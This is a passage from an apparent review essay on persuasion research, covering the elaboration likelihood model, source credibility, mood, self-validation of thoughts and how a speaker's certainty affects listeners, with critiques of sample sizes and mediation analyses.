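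The explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing separate studies with different materials and personality traits. Expertise also does not always increase scrutiny. In the exam experiment, students with nothing at stake responded slightly less to argument quality when the source was the expert commission (0.15) than when it was the school class (0.52), although the difference was not significant. An experiment that varied knowledge and honesty independently, with strong and weak arguments for each combination, would test the explanation better.

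Surprise may also affect how closely people examine a message. A speaker who argues against their own interests tends to seem honest, which should lead listeners to examine the arguments less closely. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, concluded that this holds only when the speaker's unexpected position goes against their individual interest. When it goes against the interest of their group, people may be surprised enough to examine the arguments more closely. Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002), in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, ran two experiments on a similar idea, testing whether people read more closely when a source's traits do not seem to belong together, as with an expert whom nobody likes. The effect of a trait on scrutiny may therefore depend on what else people know about the source, which would make it hard to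 list which traits increase thinking and which reduce it.

### Ambiguous arguments and bias

The best-known evidence for the bias role comes from *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, 1994). The paper uses Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, in which "systematic processing" roughly corresponds to elaboration and "heuristic processing" to reliance on cues such as credentials. Its experiment suits the elaboration likelihood model equally well because it includes an ambiguous message, which most designs omit.

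Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, the experimenters varied the importance of the task. They told some participants that they were among a few respondents, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told others that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions hardly mattered and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of both. Afterwards participants rated the machine and listed their thoughts.

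When the task was unimportant, participants liked the machine more if they had read about it in *Consumer Reports*, and the arguments made no difference. The source affected their liking directly rather than through the thoughts they listed about the machine. The cue role predicts both findings.

When the task was important, the results depended on the message:

- If the source and the arguments pointed in opposite directions, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments or Kmart gave strong ones, attitudes followed the arguments alone.
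- If they pointed in the same direction, the arguments influenced attitudes through participants' thoughts, and the source had a direct effect in addition.
- If the arguments were ambiguous, the source changed the thoughts themselves. Participants thought more favourably about the machine when the description came from *Consumer Reports* and less favourably when it came from Kmart, and their attitudes followed. The source had a direct effect here as well.

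The claim that bias requires ambiguous arguments comes from the ambiguous case, where a respected name could influence how careful readers judged a mixed description. The name could not make bad arguments persuasive or good ones unpersuasive.

It is less clear how the bias worked. The description was ambiguous because it mixed good points with poor ones, not because individual points could be taken either way. Readers who trusted the magazine may have dwelt on the good points and passed over the rest, without reinterpreting anything. Such selective attention is still bias, because it changes the balance of their thoughts, but it might not occur with a single ambiguous statistic.

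The direct effect when source and arguments agreed is hard to explain with a simple version of the elaboration likelihood model, in which careful readers of clear arguments should make little use of a cue. Perhaps participants treated a favourable report in *Consumer Reports* as evidence, since the magazine tests products. But then its name should also have had some effect when the arguments were weak. Part of the direct effect may come from the statistical method. The source and the arguments both differ between *Consumer Reports* with strong arguments and Kmart with weak ones, so only the thought listings can separate their effects. If participants failed to write down some of the thoughts the arguments prompted, part of the arguments' influence would look like a direct effect of the source.

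In a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe, students received no arguments. They learned only that 80% of students in a poll supported a comprehensive exam, or that 80% opposed it, and that the poll had covered either ten people or a thousand. When the exam would not begin for ten years, students went along with the majority directly, regardless of the poll's size. When it would begin the next year, the poll influenced students' thoughts about the exam, and those thoughts influenced their attitudes. The large poll also persuaded these students more than the small one did.

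This result agrees with the answering-machine study, since a poll could easily bias people's thoughts when there were no arguments to contradict it. The attention to sample size suggests that the poll also served as an argument, because a student who notices that ten people is a poor sample is examining the poll as evidence. The same poll therefore seems to have been a cue for students who did not care, and both evidence and a source of bias for those who did.

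### Mood in several roles

If the postulate applies to variables in general, it should also apply to those unrelated to the source, such as people's moods. A research project's summary in Grantome, a database of grants, lists the same four roles for mood.

Petty, Schumann and colleagues (1993), in *Positive Mood and Persuasion*, looked for mood's cue and bias roles in two experiments. One compared people high and low in need for cognition, and the other varied the relevance of the message. A good mood made people more favourable to the message's position whether they were thinking a lot or a little, so the averages alone suggested that mood played the same role in both cases.

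The researchers used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through another, to test whether mood affected attitudes through the thoughts that people listed. When people were thinking little, good mood improved their attitudes directly. When they were thinking hard, it led them to have more positive thoughts, and those thoughts improved their attitudes. The model predicts both results, with mood as a cue at low elaboration and as a source of bias at high elaboration.

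Path analysis cannot rule out that people wrote down thoughts to match attitudes they already had. But if everyone had done that, mood would also have appeared to affect attitudes through thoughts in people who were thinking little, and it did not. One experiment compared high and low scorers on need for cognition, who may differ in many other ways. In the other, the experimenters controlled relevance, and the results agreed.

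Mood can also change the amount of thinking. *Mood and persuasion* reports two experiments with 162 women students, who were in a happy or a sad mood when they received a message that opposed their views. Sad students were persuaded only if the arguments were strong. Happy students were equally persuaded by strong and weak arguments, unless the experimenters told them to pay attention to the content. The thoughts that students reported showed the same pattern. In the second experiment, a distracting task removed the advantage of strong arguments among sad students but made no difference to happy ones.

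The effect of the instruction to pay attention suggests that happy students could tell good arguments from bad but had not been doing so. The effect of distraction is consistent with this, because distraction can only interrupt scrutiny that is already taking place. A happy mood therefore did not just make every proposal slightly more appealing.

These results leave it unclear when each role applies. In the 1993 experiments, good mood biased the thoughts of people who were thinking hard, while in *Mood and persuasion* it seems to have kept people from thinking hard. The model can accommodate both results if the students in *Mood and persuasion* began at a moderate level of elaboration, but the main evidence that they did is the effect on scrutiny that this assumption is meant to explain.

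### Warm sources and competent sources

More recently, Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022), in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, asked whether it matters which good quality a source has. They studied groups that people stereotype as competent but cold, such as lawyers and career women, and groups stereotyped as warm but less competent, such as housewives and disabled people. Participants read a review of a shower foam that supposedly summarised the comments of 153 members of one of these groups, or of 153 students. All participants read the same mixture of strong, moderate and weak arguments.

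In the first study, with 92 participants, those who believed that the review came from a competent but cold group gave the foam an average of 3.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.45 for a warm but less competent group. Participants noticed the arguments, since they rated the features with strong support far above those with weak support (6.27 compared with 3.96). But the source did not significantly affect this gap, and thoughts were about as favourable for competent groups as for warm ones. Linne and colleagues therefore found a direct effect of competence, with no sign that it had changed the amount or direction of thinking.

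The argument role doesn't easily explain it either. People in a pilot study thought housewives knew more about the product than any other group did, yet housewives were in the less persuasive category. General competence seems to have acted as a cue among people who were also paying attention to the arguments. The elaboration likelihood model allows for that at intermediate levels of thinking, and some participants may have skimmed while others read closely. The absence of bias is harder to explain, because a mixture of strong and weak arguments allowed the source to bias careful readers in the answering-machine experiment. But this study had only 92 participants, so a small bias could easily have gone undetected.

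The second study, with 203 participants, suggests that the better cue depends on what people want. Before reading the review, participants imagined going through a course of ropes in a forest. Some focused on not touching the ropes, which was meant to make them think about accuracy, and others on holding hands and helping one another, which was meant to make them think about connection. Competent groups tended to be more persuasive for people thinking about accuracy, and warm groups for people thinking about connection. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.046). On the separate ratings of the foam's features, warm groups came out ahead overall, the reverse of the first study. As before, the source had no detectable influence on people's thoughts or on how closely they read.

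I would not draw strong conclusions from the interaction with imagined ropes, but the studies give a fair reason not to treat every favourable trait as the same kind of cue. People who want to be right may rely on different shortcuts from people who want to get along with others.

### The limits of these experiments

A factorial design can show that a variable's effect changes when people think more, but it is much less good at showing that one variable takes on all its roles, because most of these experiments test only one or two. The exam and razor studies show a cue losing its influence. The answering-machine study goes further, since the same two sources acted as cues when the task was unimportant and biased people's thoughts when it was important. The 1993 mood experiments show a similar change. Evidence that a variable can serve as an argument or affect the amount of thinking comes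 from other studies, with different sources and messages. Combining these results into a single account of "credibility" requires assuming that a Princeton professor, a consumer magazine and an honest stranger are interchangeable, and the work on honesty is a good reason to doubt that.

The evidence is weakest for moderate elaboration, because most of the designs have only two levels of thinking, high and low. Priester and Petty found that the source affected the amount of thinking in people low in need for cognition, but one might equally have predicted that these people would use the source as a cue. To test the model properly, researchers would have to create three levels of thinking, confirm them with a measure that does not involve the source, and then examine the source's effect at each level. With two sources and three kinds of message, that would take 18 groups, or 360 people at 20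 per group.

Groups of 20 are also small. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such groups' averages is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so an experiment will often miss a real difference of half a standard deviation. This is a particular problem for the multiple-roles postulate because it often predicts no effect, such as from arguments on people who are not thinking or from an irrelevant endorser on people who are. A small experiment can easily find no effect by chance. The razor study is more reassuring than most because the athletes' advantage among careful readers was slightly below zero, not just too small to be significant.

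Relevance is also an imperfect way to control thinking. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, notes that experiments on whether a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking have given "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that a stake makes people fair-minded only when they have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. If so, a stake is more likely to make students fair-minded about a fictitious razor, which they know very little about, than about exams, on which they already have plenty of ideas.

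The participants are also nearly always students. Missouri undergraduates took part in both the exam and razor experiments, and 277 of the 295 participants in the shower-foam studies were at university. Students spend much of their time evaluating arguments on subjects chosen by others, so they may respond to weak reasoning more readily than other people. There is no particular reason to think this reverses the pattern, but it could change how relevant an issue must be before a famous face or a professor's title stops persuading people.

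Finally, participants in the source experiments knew who was speaking before they finished the message, and usually before they started it. The source could therefore affect which thoughts they had, how many they had and how much they trusted those thoughts at the same time. Separating the effect on trust from the other two requires an experiment that reveals the source only after participants have thought about the message.

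## Experiments on when the source is revealed

Readers who see a manufacturer's name at the top of an article may look for faults in every paragraph. If the name appears only at the bottom, they have already formed thoughts about the arguments but may now wonder whether to trust those thoughts. The name's effect on that trust is an example of the validation role, which Petty, Briñol and Zakary Tormala introduced in 2002.

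Briñol and Petty distinguish primary cognition (people's thoughts about a proposal) from secondary cognition (their thoughts about those thoughts). For example, "This painkiller sounds slow" is a primary thought, and "I could be wrong about that" is a secondary one. Thought confidence is how sure people are of their primary thoughts. People may rely on a thought because they believe it is correct or because they feel good about it, and they disregard thoughts that seem wrong or that they dislike.

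Confidence magnifies whatever people already think. It makes those with favourable thoughts like the proposal more and those with unfavourable thoughts like it less. A simple formula for a nine-point scale, which is an illustration and not part of the model, would be:

*attitude = 5 + 4 × thought favourability × reliance on thoughts*

Favourability runs from −1 (all thoughts unfavourable) to 1 (all favourable), and reliance from 0 to 1. A reader with a favourability of 0.6 who half trusts those thoughts (reliance 0.5) gives the proposal 6.2, and one who trusts them completely (reliance 1) gives it 7.4. With a favourability of −0.6, the corresponding ratings are 3.8 and 2.6. If a reader's thoughts are evenly split, favourability is 0 and confidence makes no difference to the rating.

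Many things besides a source's reputation seem to affect how much people trust their own thoughts. Briñol and Petty list nodding, sitting up straight, and feeling happy or powerful. In a 2013 study by Briñol, Petty, Gascó and Horcajo, people wrote down positive or negative thoughts about the Mediterranean diet, then threw the page in a bin, left it on the table, or kept it in a pocket, wallet or purse. The thoughts influenced attitudes most among people who kept the page and least among those who threw it away.

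### The conditions for validation

Validation requires people to have thoughts to trust or doubt, so it should rarely affect someone who has only skimmed a message. Briñol and Petty add that people need enough motivation and ability both to have thoughts and to care about them. They therefore expect validation mainly when elaboration is high.

A 2009 study by Clark, Wegener, Briñol and Petty supports this condition. Participants read about a person and only then received a description that brought a stereotype to mind. Those who were thinking hard were more confident in their thoughts if the stereotype matched those thoughts, and the more confident they were, the more closely their recommendations followed their thoughts. Among participants who were thinking little, the stereotype worked as a cue, and thought confidence played no part.

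The remaining condition is when people learn of the source. If they learn of it only after the message, they have already formed their thoughts, and the source can more easily affect whether they rely on those thoughts. The same reasoning applies to whether an AI system states its certainty before or after its answer.

Validation does not strictly require the source to be revealed last. A reader who saw an expert's name at the start could still remember it at the end and trust their own reactions more because of it. Experiments must therefore test whether source information given early mostly works in other ways.

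### A detergent and a painkiller

Participants in Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2004) read a message with strong arguments for phosphate detergents, then learned that the information came from either a government consumer agency or a major phosphate manufacturer. Those who believed it came from the agency were more confident in their thoughts, relied on them more and liked the proposal more. Briñol and Petty argue that this happens because thoughts seem sounder when the information behind them comes from a credible source.

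The 2004 research also tested thought confidence without a source. In two studies of advertisements, greater confidence improved people's attitudes to a product if their thoughts were positive and worsened them if their thoughts were negative. This happened whether the researchers measured confidence or changed it experimentally, and it did not depend on the type of product.

The agency's advantage over the manufacturer is harder to interpret. All participants read strong arguments, and many processes can make a credible source more persuasive when the arguments are strong. Participants could have used the agency's name as a cue, or reasoned that a manufacturer would leave out its product's faults. The confidence measure supports validation, but a message with weak arguments provides a much better test, because validation then predicts that the credible source will be less persuasive.

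In two experiments from 2006, Tormala, Briñol and Petty had participants read strong or weak arguments for a fictitious painkiller called Confrin. Participants then learned that the information came from either a federal agency that researches medical products or a school report by a 14-year-old. Compared with the school report, the agency made participants like Confrin more if the arguments were strong but less if they were weak, apparently because participants then trusted their own objections more.

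Credibility helped strong arguments and hurt weak ones. As in Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo's study of field dependence, neither a simple cue nor overcorrection can explain this pattern. Ordinary bias in favour of a respected source can't explain it either, because it would not make weak arguments less persuasive.

The usual explanation of the reversal is less clear about why people would trust their objections more. Suppose one weak argument is that Confrin lasts an hour. A reader who thinks "an hour is too short" has good reason to be more confident in that objection if the figure comes from an agency. But if the argument is that Confrin comes in a pretty bottle, the thought "that doesn't matter" is equally sound whoever described the bottle. A credible source should therefore validate some objections more than others, unless it gives people a general feeling of being right. Comparing confidence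 in objections that depend on the source's facts with confidence in objections that don't would help distinguish these possibilities.

### The same attitudes by different processes

In the 2004 and 2006 experiments, participants always learned the source at the end. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2007) varied the timing in two experiments, with 90 and 82 students. The students read a message about detergents under conditions that encouraged careful thought, and learned either before or after reading whether its source was credible.

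The credible source improved attitudes by about the same amount whether it was revealed first or last. When it was revealed first, students had more favourable thoughts, which statistically accounted for their more favourable attitudes. When it was revealed last, their confidence in their thoughts accounted for the effect instead. The source therefore seems to have played the bias role when it came first and the validation role when it came last. All of the students were thinking hard, so the level of elaboration alone did not determine which role the source played.

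These experiments provide some of the most direct evidence for the multiple-roles postulate, because they varied when the source was revealed but kept the topic and the kind of source the same. A researcher who had measured only attitudes would have concluded that this timing did not matter.

The experiments were small, however. Crossing two levels of credibility with two of timing left about 22 students per combination in the larger experiment and 20 in the smaller. Showing that timing changes the source's effect on thoughts requires an interaction, meaning that the source's effect must differ reliably between the two times. A significant effect at one time and a non-significant effect at the other are not enough, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

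With 90 students, the 95% margin of error on such a difference between effects is about 0.8 standard deviations. If a credible source really raised thought favourability by half a standard deviation when it came first and not at all when it came last, an experiment of this size would detect that interaction only about one time in five. Some of the 2007 results were borderline, which is unsurprising with so few students, so the exact pattern is less certain. The finding that attitudes changed equally at both times is also imprecise, because the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

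The other weakness is the mediation analysis, the same kind of test as the path analysis in the 1993 mood experiments. It combines the effect of the source on confidence with the relation between confidence and attitudes among people who saw the same source. The experimenters assigned the source at random, so they can conclude that it caused differences in confidence, but they did not assign confidence itself. Students might have felt surer of their favourable thoughts because they already liked the detergent, which would make confidence look like a cause of attitudes when it was partly a result.

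Favourability has the same problem, so the analysis can't establish that the source worked through one and not the other. The contrast between the two timings is still better evidence than either mediation result alone, as was the contrast between high and low thinking in the mood experiments. However, the timing contrast depends on interactions that small experiments measure poorly.

Both experiments in the 2007 research tested only high elaboration, although Briñol and Petty later wrote that the research also showed that validation occurs when thinking is high and not when it is low. The stereotype study is better evidence that validation depends on high thinking, but it concerns a different variable.

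### Validation or closer reading

The pattern in the painkiller experiments also fits the amount-of-thinking role, since closer scrutiny makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. *The Bi-directional Relationship* (Collins, 2018) cites an example from Harkins and Petty in which people think longer about a claim when it comes from several sources, which widens the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments. Researchers therefore cannot tell from attitudes alone whether people scrutinized the arguments more closely or trusted their own thoughts more.

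In the roundabout example, the overlap can be complete. Suppose the engineer's readers examine the proposal closely and trust their thoughts completely. The pupil's readers could differ in either respect. These invented figures use the formula above.

| Author and explanation | Favourability, strong arguments | Favourability, weak arguments | Reliance on thoughts | Attitude, strong arguments | Attitude, weak arguments |
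|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, either explanation | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Pupil, validation | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Pupil, amount of thinking | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The two rows for the pupil show the same attitudes. Readers in one row notice the merits and faults of the arguments but doubt their own judgement, while readers in the other trust their judgement but have missed half of those merits and faults. Researchers who measured only attitudes could not tell these explanations apart, however many participants they added.

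Thought listings help distinguish validation from greater scrutiny, because validation should leave the number and favourability of thoughts unchanged, while greater scrutiny should make them more favourable after strong arguments and less favourable after weak ones. Ratings of thought confidence also help, but only to a degree, because examining a message closely may well make people more confident in their thoughts too. The most informative result would be a difference in confidence with no difference in the thoughts, although a small study could miss a real difference in the thoughts.

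Researchers sometimes also check whether thoughts predict attitudes better in one group than in another. This cannot settle the matter either, because people's attitudes generally depend more on their thoughts when they think more.

Varying when participants learn the source provides stronger evidence, because a source revealed after the message cannot have changed how closely they read it. It could still make them go over the arguments again from memory, so the safest procedure is to collect their thoughts before revealing the source. The source then cannot have influenced the recorded thoughts, although participants may still have new ones before they report their attitudes.

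Mood allows an especially clear test because the two roles predict opposite results. In *Mood and persuasion*, students who were happy when the message arrived distinguished less between strong and weak arguments than sad students did. Briñol, Petty and Barden (2007) instead made participants happy or sad after they had read a message and listed their thoughts. Argument quality then had a larger effect on the happy participants, who were also more confident in their thoughts. If happiness only reduced scrutiny, it would not have increased the effect of argument quality. These were separate studies, but the reversal would be difficult to explain without something like validation.

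The roles are harder to separate for expertise, because experts can increase or reduce scrutiny. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* reports two studies in which the direction of the effect depended on whether people already agreed with the message. When people disagreed with the message, they read it more closely if it came from an expert, because they expected strong opposition to their views. When they agreed with it, they read it more closely if it came from a non-expert, because they expected poor support for their views. These expectations accounted for the source's effect on scrutiny.

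### When experts disappoint

Gerd Bohner, Markus Ruder and Hans-Peter Erb proposed in 2002 that people expect good arguments from experts and judge the arguments they get against that standard. Weak arguments may then seem worse from an expert than from someone readers expected little from. In *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion* (2004), Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin write that, on this account, people form the expectation first and compare later arguments with it.

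In the painkiller experiments, participants learned the source only after reading the message, so they could not form an expectation beforehand. They could still have compared the message afterwards with what they would expect from that source. Someone who has just read a poor case for Confrin and learns that it came from a federal agency may think, "Is that the best they could do?" This is a new unfavourable thought about the message, whereas validation involves greater trust in thoughts the person already had.

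Disappointment explains only half of the result. If readers judge arguments against what they expect, strong arguments from a 14-year-old should pleasantly surprise them, and might persuade them more than the same arguments from an agency. Participants instead liked Confrin more when the strong arguments came from the agency. Doubts about the schoolchild's facts could explain this, but the full explanation would then involve two processes, while validation involves only one.

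A late description of the author may also contradict what readers have already inferred. Reimer and colleagues gave 97 psychology students in Basel an article about a change to their own course requirements. The researchers described the author as either an older psychology student close to finishing a master's degree or a younger chemistry student. On a scale from −4 to 4, participants rated the psychology student's expertise at 1.84 after strong arguments and 0.02 after weak ones, and the chemistry student's at 0.96 and −0.50. The arguments affected perceived expertise more than the description did. Participants' attitudes also depended on the arguments, but the description did not significantly affect them.

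Before the Confrin participants learned who had written the weak message, they had probably concluded that the author knew little. They would therefore have been surprised to learn that the source was a federal agency, but not that it was a 14-year-old. Surprise might have led them to reconsider the arguments, in which case the source would still have affected how much they thought, even though it was revealed after the message.

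Another explanation requires neither disappointment nor confidence in one's thoughts. An agency with a research staff should be able to find good arguments for a drug if any exist, so a poor case from the agency is evidence that the drug is poor. A schoolchild might have missed them. Suppose that half of all new painkillers work, and that the agency finds strong arguments for 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. For the schoolchild, the figures are 60% and 40%. After reading strong arguments, a reader should give the drug a 90% chance of working if the source is the agency and a 60% chance if it is the child. After weak arguments, the chances are 10% and 40%.

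The whole reversal could arise if sensible readers treated the source and the quality of its arguments together as evidence. In the model's terms, this is closer to the argument role, although a credential can add different amounts to strong and weak messages. Confidence ratings would not easily rule out this explanation, because these readers would also have good reason to feel more confident in their objections.

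Studies of nodding, mood and sheets of paper avoid this problem because their manipulations, such as having people put a page in their pocket, give no information about the topic, such as the Mediterranean diet. They make it more plausible that people can trust their thoughts more for reasons unrelated to the evidence, but they do not establish that the agency's name had this effect in the case of Confrin. An experiment could ask participants whether better arguments for the drug probably exist, or tell them that the researchers had chosen the arguments at random from a longer list. If the reversal disappeared when participants were told the choice was random, readers had probably been drawing conclusions from what the agency left out.

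### Earlier experiments on late identification

Long before the idea of validation was proposed, researchers varied when people learned of a message's source. Their results bear on the 1978 finding by Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt that a highly credible source could be less persuasive than a less credible one. Sternthal and colleagues attributed this to the audience's existing opinions. People who agree with a proposal may leave its defence to an expert, but think of supporting arguments themselves if its advocate seems less capable. People who disagree tend to hold back their objections when the source is an expert, which makes the expert more persuasive to them.

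This explanation requires people to know the source while they are thinking. Naming the source late should therefore reduce these differences, and experiments have generally found that it does. Late naming makes credible sources more persuasive to people who already agree, and it makes less credible sources more persuasive to people who don't.

Validation predicts changes in the same directions. People who agree with a message mostly have favourable thoughts, so learning at the end that the source is credible should strengthen their support. People who disagree mostly have objections, which a less credible source should weaken. If late identification only removes the source's influence on people's thoughts, credible and less credible sources should end up equally persuasive. If it also validates thoughts, the source that is more persuasive when identified early should become the less persuasive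 one when identified late. The older finding that differences shrink is therefore compatible with validation but provides little evidence for it.

Learning about a source after the message can also have a delayed effect. In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues reported 16 computer-controlled experiments on the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive some time after people learn of a reason to discount it. They obtained the effect reliably when participants noted the important arguments, learned of the reason to discount the message after receiving it, and immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. The 2007 detergent experiments used a manipulation of credibility adapted from this work.

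The first two of those requirements resemble the conditions for validation. Someone who has thought through a strong message and then learns that its source is disreputable may stop relying on their favourable thoughts without forgetting them. If the doubt fades faster than the thoughts, the message should regain some of its influence. The sleeper experiments were not designed to test this explanation, and other accounts of forgetting would fit as well. Still, a useful follow-up to the 2007 research would be to measure thought confidence again some weeks later. If the source had instead biased the thoughts themselves, its effect should be harder to undo by forgetting the source.

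### When credibility lowers confidence

Credible sources do not always make people more confident in their thoughts. In a 2013 study by Clark and colleagues, which Briñol and Petty describe, participants expected to evaluate either a message's proposal or its source. They then received strong or weak arguments and information about the source's credibility. As in the painkiller experiments, participants judging the proposal were more confident in their thoughts when the source was credible, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

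For those who were judging the source, confidence depended on whether its credibility matched its arguments. After weak arguments, they were more confident if the source had low credibility. This makes sense because someone who has just decided that a speaker is incompetent will feel vindicated to learn that the speaker has no qualifications, and less sure if the speaker turns out to be a professor. The effect on confidence can reverse depending on the question people are trying to answer, even when the proposal, arguments and source are the same.

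What people want to believe may also matter. *Source Credibility and Persuasion*, a set of three studies on validation, found that when people disagreed with a message that had weak arguments, a source with low rather than high credibility validated their thoughts. In the second study, this happened among participants who were highly motivated to defend their opinions. In the third, the message agreed with participants' views and had strong arguments, and the results were consistent with a credible source validating the thoughts of those who were highly motivated to bolster their existing beliefs.

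These findings do not contradict the Confrin result, since Confrin was a fictitious painkiller and participants had no existing opinion of it to defend. But they make validation harder to test, because a credible source can raise or lower confidence depending on the message's position, the reader's motives and what the reader is judging. Researchers can make a firm prediction only if they specify all three beforehand.

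Combined with the work on scrutiny, these findings also suggest an experiment. If a message is weak and people disagree with it, naming an expert source at the start should make them read more closely, so the expert should be less persuasive than a non-expert. If people learn the source at the end, a non-expert should strengthen their objections and be less persuasive than an expert. Timing would then change which source is more persuasive, as well as how it persuades. That result would be much easier to interpret than the equal attitudes found in 2007.

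### Evidence since 2015

More recent studies support the general idea that confidence magnifies the effect of people's thoughts. In *Attitudes toward hiring people with disabilities*, Requero et al. (2020) had participants write positive or negative thoughts about a proposal to bring people with disabilities into companies. Whether the thoughts were positive or negative affected attitudes more when participants were confident in them. Requero et al. measured confidence in the first study and manipulated it in the second. The manipulation answers part of the objection to mediation analyses, because participants did not determine their own confidence.

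But writing one-sided thoughts on request differs from reaching one's own conclusions about a message. The studies also did not compare learning about the source early with learning about it late. They are evidence for the link between confidence and attitudes, which is only one part of the explanation for the detergent results.

*Self-validation theory* (2023) extends the theory beyond persuasion to performance, on the principle that any salient thought influences judgement and action more when people see it as more valid. Confidence can therefore improve or impair performance, depending on what someone is thinking at the time.

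The 2007 timing result does not seem to have a published direct replication, and most of the experiments on validation come from a small group of frequent collaborators. A replication could use existing materials but would need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation between credibility and timing, researchers would need about 125 people in each of the four groups, or 500 in all. Adding a weak message would double the total to 1,000, but it would let researchers test whether the credible source becomes less persuasive when revealed at the end, which they cannot test with a strong message alone.

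## Experiments on how certain a human speaker sounds

A speaker's certainty, unlike their expertise, can change from one sentence to the next. An engineer may be sure that a roundabout will reduce accidents but doubt that it will shorten queues. Listeners can use stated certainty to judge the speaker, a particular claim, or both, so its roles are even harder to separate than those of expertise.

### Words, numbers and tone of voice

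Speakers signal doubt with hedges such as "probably", "might" and "I think", and confidence with boosters such as "definitely" and "clearly". They can also express their certainty as a number, as a forecaster does when giving a 70% chance of rain. Pitch, intonation, speed and loudness also affect how sure a speaker sounds. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews the effects of these vocal features on persuasion.

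These forms may have different effects. Lowering the pitch at the end of "The tax will fund health programmes" makes a speaker sound surer without changing the claim. Changing "will" to "might" changes the claim and makes it a weaker reason for the tax. An experimenter who adds hedges to a strong message may therefore weaken its arguments.

Stating a probability as a number also changes the claim, but it lets listeners check how accurate the speaker is over time. They can't do this with a firm tone of voice, because it doesn't specify how often the speaker should be right. Someone who says "90%" on twenty occasions should be right on about eighteen of them.

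Hedges tend to be more persuasive when they imply a higher likelihood ("probably" rather than "might") or present a claim as the speaker's own view, because such hedges make the speaker seem more confident. Counting the hedges in a message is therefore a crude way to measure how certain it sounds.

### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a speaker who sounds surer knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One advisor gave moderate probabilities and was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. The second and third experiments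 also showed that the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

This kind of overconfidence is easy to miss. Suppose two advisors each forecast whether a stock will rise or fall, twenty times, and each is right thirteen times. One always claims to be 65% certain and the other 95%. The first advisor's stated confidence matches the results, while the second would have needed to be right nineteen times. A client who checks only whether each stock moved as predicted will find them equally accurate, and may prefer the one who sounded sure.

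These experiments do not establish the cue role, despite the word "heuristic". The probabilities were the substance of the advice, so students had no separate arguments to examine or ignore. Students could also have sensibly reasoned that better information justifies more extreme forecasts.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, a 2025 paper by Palmeira and Heath, comes closer to testing the role of thinking. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice, product performance and sports. They no longer differed from less reflective people when other cues suggested that the situation was highly certain. Reflective people apparently considered whether anyone could be that sure about the question.

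Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied. Greater variation could help them even if it lowered their average confidence. This makes sense because an advisor who gives one team a 55% chance and another a 90% chance appears able to tell a close match from an easy one.

The elaboration likelihood model would predict something similar, since people who think little would use certainty as a cue and people who think more would treat it as evidence. But reflective people may also know more about forecasting, and these participants were judging the advisor's expertise rather than a proposal.

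### Tone of voice as a cue and as a bias

The best evidence for the cue and bias roles comes from *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019). In its first experiment, 394 participants heard a passage about the benefits of phosphate-based laundry detergent. The researchers digitally edited the recording so that the voice was fast or slow and had falling or rising intonation at the ends of sentences. They also raised or lowered participants' motivation and ability to think about the passage.

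Speed and intonation both affected how confident the speaker seemed. Among participants who were thinking hard, a confident voice produced more favourable thoughts, which influenced their attitudes. Among those who were thinking little, it influenced attitudes directly, without changing their thoughts. Guyer's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* (2016), reports the same two patterns in a second experiment that varied the speaker's pitch.

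As in the answering-machine study, a single variable seems to have changed from a cue to a source of bias as people thought more. The result with pitch makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to fast speech or falling intonation.

However, the experiment varied the speaker's voice but not the quality of the arguments. If the arguments for the detergent were good, a voice that made people listen more closely would also have given them more favourable thoughts. People who are already thinking hard cannot listen much more closely, so bias is the more likely explanation, but a second version of the passage with weak arguments would have tested this better.

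Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade them does not seem to protect listeners. Scientific American describes experiments in which a persuasive tone of voice influenced listeners because it made the speakers seem confident, even when the listeners said they knew the speakers' agenda. The flexible correction model may explain this. Listeners can recognise a sales pitch without suspecting that the tone of voice has affected their opinion of the product, and they would then have no reason to correct for it.

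### Certain novices and doubtful experts

Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala proposed in 2010 that the effect of certainty depends on who expresses it. People expect experts to be sure of themselves and novices to be less so, which makes a hesitant expert or an emphatic novice surprising. Karmarkar and Tormala argued that this surprise makes people more involved in the message, and called the idea the incongruity hypothesis.

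Three experiments varied the source's expertise and certainty, using materials such as a restaurant recommendation. Non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, and experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. Surprise and involvement helped explain the results. One experiment also varied argument quality, and the surprising combinations no longer had an advantage when the arguments were weak. If people simply liked uncertain experts and certain non-experts, the advantage should have appeared with weak arguments too. The pattern fits the amount-of-thinking role, because people who look closely at a weak case have no reason to be persuaded by it.

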